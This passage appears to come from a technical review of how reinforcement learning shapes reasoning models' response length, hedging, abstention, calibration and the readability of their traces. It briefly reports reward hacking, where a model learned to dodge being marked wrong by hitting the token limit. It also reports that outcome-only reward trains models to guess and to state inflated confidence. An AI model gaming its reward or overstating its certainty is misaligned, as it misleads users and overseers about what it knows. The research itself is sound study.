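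Something similar happened in the Skywork run. At first, about 40% of responses hit the 8K-token limit before finishing. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply. The finished responses began to improve only later.

He, Liu and colleagues then removed the hidden penalty. In one version, they excluded unfinished responses from both the update and the group's average reward. The finished responses became more accurate, but a growing share of responses hit the limit, and overall accuracy fell. The researchers call this reward hacking, presumably because the model could avoid being marked wrong by running out of space. This is good evidence that the limit caused much of the shortening. When they tested the models with a 32K-token limit, all versions were equally accurate, so the penalty had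 reduced token use without reducing accuracy.

Other developers do exclude unfinished responses. According to the model card for *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, this preserves long reasoning, and a model trained with a 32K limit could then use 64K.

Models also adapt to much tighter limits. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of RL, but that share soon fell to a low level. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), where answers share a single token budget, the average output fell from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens while the average accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. The limit stayed the same, so the change came from the model. However, a tight limit may reduce the variety in the model's choice of tokens, which leaves RL fewer alternatives to compare. *FastCuRL* (2025) reports that this variety dropped quickly with limits of 4K to 12K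 but held steady with 16K to 24K.

### The length bias in GRPO

The training formula can change length even when length has no effect on success. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, a step of the original GRPO follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Every token in the response therefore gets a weight proportional to $A_i/|y_i|$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out what this division does. In a group where half the responses are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the weights are as follows.

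| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. If the model's short wrong answers begin with "Clearly" and its long ones with "Hmm", the update penalizes "Clearly" ten times as much as "Hmm", so the model's wrong answers become longer. Among correct answers, the update favors short ones because their per-token reward is larger.

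These two effects partly offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pushes on length would cancel if correct and wrong responses began in the same ways and had the same mix of lengths. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point, and judges the bias to be minor in GRPO but stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The bias matters more when a model can distinguish the problems it is likely to fail, since it can then write more on those alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets push length up through this division until the model solves most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a related effect with a simpler method of fine-tuning a model on its own responses. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced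 longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides each response's loss by a constant instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. With the division, the same difference in reward counts about twice as much on a question solved in one of 16 responses as on a question solved in eight of 16.

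The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained once with GRPO and once with the corrected formula, Dr. GRPO, with a reward for correct answers only. In both runs, responses grew as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they did not. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same difference. The GRPO formula therefore caused some of the growth that researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning, but not all of it, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO.

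Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. By November 2026, the practical RL training guide *What Broke & Why* was presenting Dr. GRPO as a standard fix.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that failure lengthens responses but think this explanation is too simple, because a longer response increases both the number of terms in the sum and the divisor. They argue that under GRPO, a negative advantage makes the model less likely to produce the end token where it did, so it tends to write more, while a positive advantage makes it more likely to stop there. This effect doesn't depend on dividing by length, so it could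 persist under Dr. GRPO.

They also analysed PPO, which usually gives most of the credit to tokens near the end of a response. Let $R$ be the final reward minus the reward that training had predicted just before the end, and $T$ the number of tokens. If the predictions change little along the way, a token $k$ steps before the end gets about $\lambda^k R$, where $\lambda$ is typically 0.95. The average over the response is

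$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k R \;\approx\; \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $R = -0.5$, this is about −0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and −0.01 for one of 1,000. The penalty shrinks with length because of the division by $T$, which Liu and colleagues regard as an error in PPO software. The two papers describe much the same bias, at least for PPO.

Fatemi and colleagues predict that training on problems a model never solves will lengthen its responses, and training on problems it occasionally solves will shorten them. They tested this on models distilled from R1. When they used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it never solved, the training loss fell as responses grew longer. They then trained on sets of four AIME problems that the model solved 16%, 25% or 37.5% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter on every set, with both PPO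 and GRPO.

In a larger test, they trained two distilled models with PPO on just eight problems and measured them on several benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| 1.5B, science questions | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6 | 53.1 |
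| 7B, MATH500 | 3,718 | 2,041 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10,510 | 6,632 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| 7B, science questions | 1,093 | 701 | 50.7 | 58.1 |

Training on very few problems can evidently halve the response length a model learned by imitation. Fatemi and colleagues write that accuracy held or improved, which is true of the average, but accuracy fell slightly on every mathematics benchmark, and the improvement came from the science questions. The PPO reward was −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, so a response that hit the length limit could score lower than one that guessed.

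On problems the model never solves, GRPO behaved very differently from PPO. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty drove training, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. A penalty meant to keep the model close to its demonstrations can therefore make its responses much shorter than those demonstrations when there is no other training signal.

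### What happens to distilled length

Many later runs followed DeepScaleR's approach. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 28.8% of the 2024 AIME. They trained it with a limit on response length, which they raised in steps to save computing time. Its accuracy reached 33% with a limit of 8K tokens, 38% with 16K and 43% with 24K. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, describes an outcome-only reward but gives no token counts for the responses.

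Two other groups trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and reported lengths. He, Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, and *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar run at Nvidia. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the limit at 16K throughout. The Skywork lengths were measured on AIME problems and the others on training problems, so lengths are comparable only within a run.

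| Run and stage | Tokens per response | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, before RL | about 12,500 | 55.5 |
| Skywork, after 8K stage | about 5,400 | about the same |
| Skywork, after later stages | longer again | 69.8 |
| AceReason, after 8K stage | about 4,000 | 55 |
| AceReason, after 16K stage | about 6,500 | 62 |
| JustRL, before RL | 7,000–8,000 | 29.9 |
| JustRL, after 1,000 steps | 4,000–5,000 | rising |
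| JustRL, after 4,380 steps | 4,000–5,000 | 52.6 |

None of these runs preserved the imitated length. The Skywork model wrote 5,400 tokens even when the test allowed 32K, so it had learned to write shorter responses and was not just being cut off. None of the three runs in the table used a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the models close to the long demonstrations. The GRPO length bias can't explain the changes in the Skywork and AceReason runs, because both averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of dividing by each response's length.

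Responses regained some of their length when the token limit rose. Within 500 steps of the change from 8K to 16K, the AceReason model's responses grew from 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and its accuracy rose by seven points. Both then levelled off, with length still well below the limit. Raising the limit to 24K and 32K produced a similar pattern. Shortening had initially lowered this model's accuracy, which took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover under the 8K limit. However, runs that started at 16K or 24K ended up less accurate than the one that started at 8K.

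The rise in accuracy is consistent with RL cutting the idle checking and the later growth in length being useful search. But these length curves don't separate search from repeated checking or wordy phrasing. The model could also have learned to say the same things in fewer words, which may affect how readable its traces are.

JustRL shows that a model can shorten its responses without a tight length limit. He, Qu and colleagues call this natural compression, though their 16K-token limit still cut off some responses. Fatemi and colleagues found that the same distilled model's wrong answers to AIME problems averaged about 14,300 tokens, compared with 7,500 for its correct ones. RL on problems the model sometimes solves would therefore favour shorter responses even if the limit were higher. In JustRL, adding an explicit penalty for responses close to the limit made accuracy on the AIME level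 off at 50% instead of 55%, and the model's choice of tokens became much less varied.

### Models that start with short traces

RL from a base model usually makes responses longer, as it did for R1-Zero and for Wan and colleagues' Qwen model. In the puzzles Cai and colleagues studied, whether responses grew longer or shorter depended on which pattern the model had imitated.

RL can remove text that comes after the final answer, even in a model whose responses start short. Wu (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a limit of 1,500 tokens and counted the tokens after the answer. Accuracy stopped improving within 30 steps, but this extra text kept shrinking until training ended at step 93. Most of it came from a few extremely long responses, which became rarer. Responses containing program code tended to have more of it, and code also became less common. If responses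 with code succeeded less often, RL would have removed the extra text along with the code, without any direct pressure on text after the answer.

Models that start RL with long or short responses may end with similar lengths. DAPO-32B was trained from a base model with a 16K-token limit, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, puts its eventual response length at about 5,000 tokens. The JustRL model started from long distilled traces, trained on the same problems with the same limit, and came down to between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. This suggests that the problems and the limit determine the final length more than the demonstrations do. But DAPO-32B is about twenty times larger, and its training included an explicit length penalty that JustRL left out, so the match could be a coincidence.

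## Hedging and admitted uncertainty

A model that is unsure how many primes lie below 50 can show it in three ways. It can write "maybe 1 counts as well" in its reasoning trace, answer 15 and add that it is 70% sure, or reply that it doesn't know. People call all three hedging, but a reward for correct answers affects each one differently.

### What the reward pays for

Doubt expressed in the reasoning trace comes before the final answer, so it can help the model reach the correct one. If it does, RL makes it more common, as it does with any other useful trait.

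The confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whether the model calls it certain or a wild guess. RLVR prompts often don't ask for a confidence figure. In those cases training never samples one, so any change in the figures the model gives later is a side effect.

When only correct answers earn reward, training favours guessing over declining to answer. If a guess is right 10% of the time, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If the model declines in 20% of its responses, the push on declining is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.016, the same size as the push towards double-checking in the earlier example, but in the opposite direction. In a GRPO group of 16 with one lucky guess, that guess gets an advantage of about +3.9, while an honest "I don't know" gets −0.26, the same as a wrong answer. A penalty of 0.2 points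 per wrong answer would reverse this, because guessing would then earn 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 on average, less than the 0 for declining.

If a question has no answer, every response scores 0, so the question gives GRPO no training signal. A model that stops declining such questions must therefore have learned to do so from questions that do have answers.

### A teacher that has read the solution

The most direct evidence on expressed uncertainty comes from comparing GRPO with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is both student and teacher. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, usually the correct solution. Self-distillation trains on the model's own text, as RL does, but it scores the wording, as SFT does, rather than only the outcome.

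A model that has been given the solution has little reason to express doubt. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher, whose prompt contains the answer 15, gives it 0.01. The natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −3.9, so training strongly discourages the word, even if the student needed it to catch a mistake. Training the same model on the same problems with each method therefore shows how expressed doubt changes when training scores the wording and when it doesn't.

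In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured how the extra information changes a model's writing. They used the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and 100 problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts. They counted ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

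| Information in the prompt | Share correct (%) | Tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Plus the final write-up of a correct solution, without its trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Plus a response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Plus the full solution with its trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop. Doubt words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

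The researchers then trained models on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems, with either GRPO or a self-distillation method called SDPO. In the distilled model, GRPO slightly increased the number of doubt words and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the teacher was given the full solution, SDPO removed many of the doubt words, and accuracy fell by about 40% on the AIME and about 15% on an easier contest. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was given only the final write-up.

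GRPO's effect on doubt words depended on how many the model already used. Qwen3-8B can reason at length or answer directly. In its long-reasoning mode, it used even more doubt words than the distilled model, and GRPO reduced them while accuracy on new problems stayed about level. In its direct mode, it used few, and GRPO quickly added more as its training score rose. We would expect this if some doubt is useful and the rest is habit, but longer responses also tend to contain more doubt words, and GRPO can change response length for other reasons. SDPO reduced doubt words in both modes, and the model ended below its starting accuracy on the AIME.

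To test whether losing doubt words causes the harm, Kim, Luo and colleagues ran GRPO again on the distilled model but set the advantage of every occurrence of ten such words to −0.5 or lower, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. The smaller loss may be because the list leaves out many ways of expressing doubt. The penalty also applies to "check" and "might" in sentences that express no doubt, so the test doesn't isolate doubt completely.

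A model that has effectively learned its test questions can stop expressing doubt without performing worse, but doing so hurts it on new kinds of problems. On a set of chemistry questions, SDPO beat GRPO with much shorter responses, but the training and test questions came from the same six main types. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO also reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. Its performance on unfamiliar problems was worst when it had trained on the fewest problems.

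### Is "Wait" a matter of style?

In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) split tokens into task tokens, such as numbers and operators, and style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks. They measured how much adding a correct solution to the prompt changed the log-probability of each token the model had written without it. The average change was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, so most of what a student learns from a teacher that sees the solution is style. They call this privilege-induced style drift.

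The remedy, RLCSD, uses a second copy of the teacher that is given a wrong solution, presented exactly as the right one is and labelled as correct. Both copies write more briskly because they have a solution to follow. Subtracting one copy's log-probabilities from the other's cancels much of that shared change and leaves more of the difference between right and wrong. RLCSD uses the result to strengthen or weaken GRPO's advantage on selected tokens, usually 20–30% of them, without ever reversing its sign.

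| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| SDPO | 48.9 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| GRPO | 55.1 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| RLCSD | 56.5 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 |

The figures are average accuracies on three sets of contest mathematics. For the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCSD without the wrong-solution copy scored 74.8%, below the untrained model, and its responses got shorter, so the contrast with that copy matters a good deal. But SDPO did far less damage here than in the distilled model that Kim, Luo and colleagues trained, and it slightly improved Olmo, so a 40% loss is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

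Pan and colleagues classify "Wait" as style under their definition because it carries no mathematical content. But models got worse when training removed such words, which fits the earlier explanation that a trained model relies on them as cues.

### Most doubts are false alarms

A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tested whether expressing doubt helps a model that rarely does so. The researchers took failed solutions from two Qwen base models, cut them off partway, and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Although the sentence didn't indicate where the error was, inserting it rescued around 15% of the failures. When the researchers cut off only the last tenth of a solution, almost none recovered without the inserted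 sentence.

When reasoning models doubt their work unprompted, the work is usually sound. GPT-5 judged that only about 24% of the corrections four reasoning models made on mere suspicion came in solutions that had gone wrong. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections leave the answer unchanged. Outcome reward may still keep the habit, because a justified doubt can raise the reward from 0 to 1 and the reward doesn't count the extra tokens that false alarms add.

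Supervised fine-tuning can remove the habit of expressing doubt with very little data. In one experiment, researchers told models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 solutions from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. Although all of these solutions were correct, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 30% for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 43% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

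This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's theory that uncertainty can't affect later reasoning until the model puts it into words. A language model's computation at each token also draws on its internal activity at earlier tokens, and the Qwen model in the Countdown experiment kept rejecting failed sums after it had stopped commenting on them.

### Declining to answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after RL. All the training problems had answers, so the models were never rewarded for declining, despite the instruction.

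The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for responding "I don't know" to them. To make these versions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a necessary fact or make it vague.

| Model | Declines unanswerable problems, ordinary RL (%) | Same, with 10% unanswerable (%) | AMC 2023 accuracy, ordinary RL (%) | Same, with 10% unanswerable (%) |
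|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 55 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 57 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 57 | 47 |

Mixing in 1% unanswerable problems had little effect on any model, and the smallest model needed 30%. Accuracy fell by at most five points on grade-school problems, but it fell more on the contest problems in the table. The reward itself could cause this. If a model can't tell whether a hard problem is broken, declining earns 0.1 on average, and trying earns 0.9 times its chance of solving an intact one. Declining earns more when that chance is below about 11%, so the model learns to decline its hardest problems as well as the broken ones.

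The model also declined more questions outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions to 99%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But their answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question could also score close to 100%.

Imitation can weaken abstention even without RL. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, many of them impossible to answer as posed, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the owner hasn't mentioned. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model and s1, abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary versions they came from. Both had learned only by imitating traces. Their own traces sometimes expressed doubt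 but still ended in a definite answer, so a model can copy a hesitant manner without becoming more willing to decline to answer. In Tülu 3, an open model, the separate RLVR stage also reduced abstention.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models are still worse at abstaining than their instruction-tuned versions, and that they write at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. As its title indicates, rewarding efficient reasoning improves abstention.

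### Paying for honest confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this directly. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty called the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

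Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it reports 30%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 90%, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

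When a model is unsure, RLCR teaches it to guess and report low confidence rather than decline to answer. An honest best guess earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is 0.09 in the example and 0.01 for the guess that is right 10% of the time. Giving an answer the model knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, avoids the penalty but earns 0.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs before training. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

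| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on six other sets (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

RLVR appears to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it elsewhere. The models' stated confidence probably rose by about the same amount on both kinds of test. If they were overconfident throughout, adding the calibration error to the accuracy puts their average stated confidence at about 93% before RLVR and about 100% after it. Accuracy rose towards that level on HotpotQA but not elsewhere. After RLVR, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it had been little better before.

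*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar rise in Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off. GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Confidence rose in these runs, although a trait that the reward ignores should drift in no particular direction. One possible reason is that RL concentrates probability on fewer responses, which may make the model more confident in whatever it writes.

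The reward affected calibration much more than the wording of the prompt did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 even without that analysis. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training works so well because the pretrained model already contains a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong, and calibration training mainly improves how the model turns this signal into stated confidence.

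### Do reasoning models know when they are wrong?

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 4 points, against 13 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Calibration improved as the trace went on and worsened when the researchers removed the exploring and backtracking.

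Yoon and colleagues' tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in its long-reasoning mode. This is probably a copying error, so the exact count may be wrong. The general result doesn't contradict the RLVR experiments, because the comparisons differ. Damani and colleagues compared one model before and after outcome reward, and its traces were short, about 90 tokens on HotpotQA. Yoon and colleagues compared models that write long, hesitant traces with models that don't, and the distilled model in the example had not itself been trained with RL. Long traces that weigh alternatives seem to give a model better grounds for its confidence figure, while rewarding only correct answers does not encourage it to report lower confidence.

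### Confident habits outlast a penalty

Overconfidence can persist even when the reward penalizes it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, whether or not the responses were right. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, which uses such a reward. Average calibration improved, but the model kept giving a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its confidence was only 10% lower.

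The cause is that reinforcement only weakly strengthens a trait the model rarely shows. Suppose a model with a 30% chance of being right reports 90% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other one. Reporting 30% receives 0.36 more reward on average, but the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.36 ≈ 0.004. If the model used the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times stronger.

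Wang and colleagues solve this by priming the model. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a correct response gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15, so the average target is still 0.30. They balance the data so that every target is equally common, then fine-tune the model on it. On wrong responses they train only the confidence figure, so the model doesn't learn the faulty reasoning.

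| Training of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics (points) | Calibration error, other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| RLVR | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| Priming only | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| RLCR only | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| Priming, then RLCR | 8.6 | 18.2 |

Priming alone made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones outside mathematics, but RLCR then raised this ability above its original level. The model learned to state a range of confidence figures during SFT and learned when to use them during RL. Mean accuracy was also slightly higher with priming than without it. In an earlier attempt, Damani and colleagues primed a model with 500 examples that included R1's analyses of uncertainty. After RLCR on mathematics, this model was better calibrated than one trained without priming, but its accuracy on other subjects was lower, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%.

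Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report that models trained with calibration rewards remain overconfident on unfamiliar questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that on programming tasks such models give the same few confidence scores to right and wrong answers, and proposes training a separate confidence readout instead of rewarding scores that the model writes as text.

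## Whether reasoning stays readable and informative

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by RL without demonstrations, tended to switch between English and Chinese mid-trace. Its reward depended on the answer and the tags, so mixing languages carried no penalty. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that this reward made the traces more readable but lowered performance.

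Mixing languages may have helped R1-Zero reason, perhaps because some steps are shorter in one language than in the other. But the bonus for keeping to the target language may also have competed with the reward for correct answers. Suppose a correct response has half its trace in another language, and an incorrect response is entirely in the target language. If the bonus counts as much as the answer, they score 1.5 and 1, so the correct response leads by half a point instead of a full point. This smaller lead could reduce accuracy even if mixing languages didn't help the model reason.

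### Defining language drift

Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing is a real case of language drift, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. One clearer example they give is that users of Anthropic's Claude models complain of sentences like "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Another is a trace by OpenAI's GPT-5, uncovered by the evaluation group METR, that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above".

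They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as its average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P^{\text{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $P^{\text{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for the prompt $x$. Nobody can compute it, so the theory treats it as fixed but unknown.

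Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the KL penalty in RL. The KL penalty averages over the model's text and grows when the model writes what the reference model would rarely write. Their measure averages over human text and grows when the model rarely writes what people would. It is infinite if the model never gives a response that people occasionally give.

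### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They treat an RLVR run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. At every step, a run can mix in a little more of a policy that always writes the trace least probable in human language and then gives the right answer, so the drift grows without limit while the expected reward never falls. The proof holds for any starting model, including one that has just learned to imitate clear, readable demonstrations.

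SFT, by contrast, limits how far a model's writing can drift from human language. Loss on the demonstrations never rises during an SFT run, and it would rise if the model stopped writing text like them. The limit depends on how far the demonstrations are from human language. That distance is fixed but can be large, so a student that imitates a teacher with strange traces can end up writing strangely too.

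The last theorem states that limiting drift limits reward. Whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a reward can permit drift without causing it, so these results are weaker than they sound. They cite *RL's Razor*, which argues that RL tends toward solutions close to the starting model. That would keep drift small wherever the model can already solve the task in ordinary language.

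Their version of RLVR also has no KL penalty. With a penalty, if the whole objective never falls below its starting value, the divergence from the reference model can't exceed $1/\beta$, because the reward can rise by at most 1. This limit is 25 with the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* and 1,000 with the one in R1-Zero. For a policy that always writes the same trace, the divergence is the negative logarithm of that trace's probability under the reference model, which would be in the thousands for a few hundred random tokens. The penalty therefore rules out the policy in the proof. It still leaves plenty of room for milder oddities, and R1-Zero's limit reset each time DeepSeek replaced the reference model. The Skywork, AceReason and JustRL runs had no KL penalty.

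A bigger problem with the theorem about reward comes from the definition of drift. Suppose people solve a problem correctly nine times in ten, and a model writes what they would write but makes mistakes less often. A person could have written every one of the model's traces.

| Model's error rate | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 10% (same as people) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 1.06 |

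The drift keeps growing as the errors disappear, but the language never becomes harder to read. The theorem would hold even for a model that wrote flawless textbook solutions, so it doesn't establish that high reward requires unreadable traces.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from changes in the answers, even if the traces stay the same. They reply that this still counts as drift because the traces would then mean something different. For example, on a problem too hard for people, a model that kept to human traces would write faulty working followed by the right answer. Their reply is fair for a model that doesn't change its traces, but a model could also write new, correct working in plain English, and the definition would count that as drift too.

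### An experiment with school problems

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with human-written solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with SFT, using different random seeds. They expected RLVR to cause drift when a model had to discover new behaviour, but little when it could rely on behaviour sharpening.

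To measure readability, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the partial traces to three small instruction-following models. These models had to predict the trained model's answer, right or wrong, without seeing the question. A trace counted as legible if they could do this from part of it. The legibility figures below add up the difference between RLVR and SFT over all the cut-off points, and a negative figure means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

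| Base model | Accuracy before training, first / last answer (%) | After RLVR (%) | After SFT (%) | Legibility of RLVR relative to SFT | Same, at matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 / 2 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 / 1 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41 / 20 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Accuracy before training is given as two figures because the base models didn't stop after answering. They went on to invent and answer further questions, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases where its last one was not, so it could gain about two-thirds of its improvement just by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. This fits the hypothesis, since Qwen was the only model that could rely mainly on sharpening and the only one whose reasoning did not become less legible.

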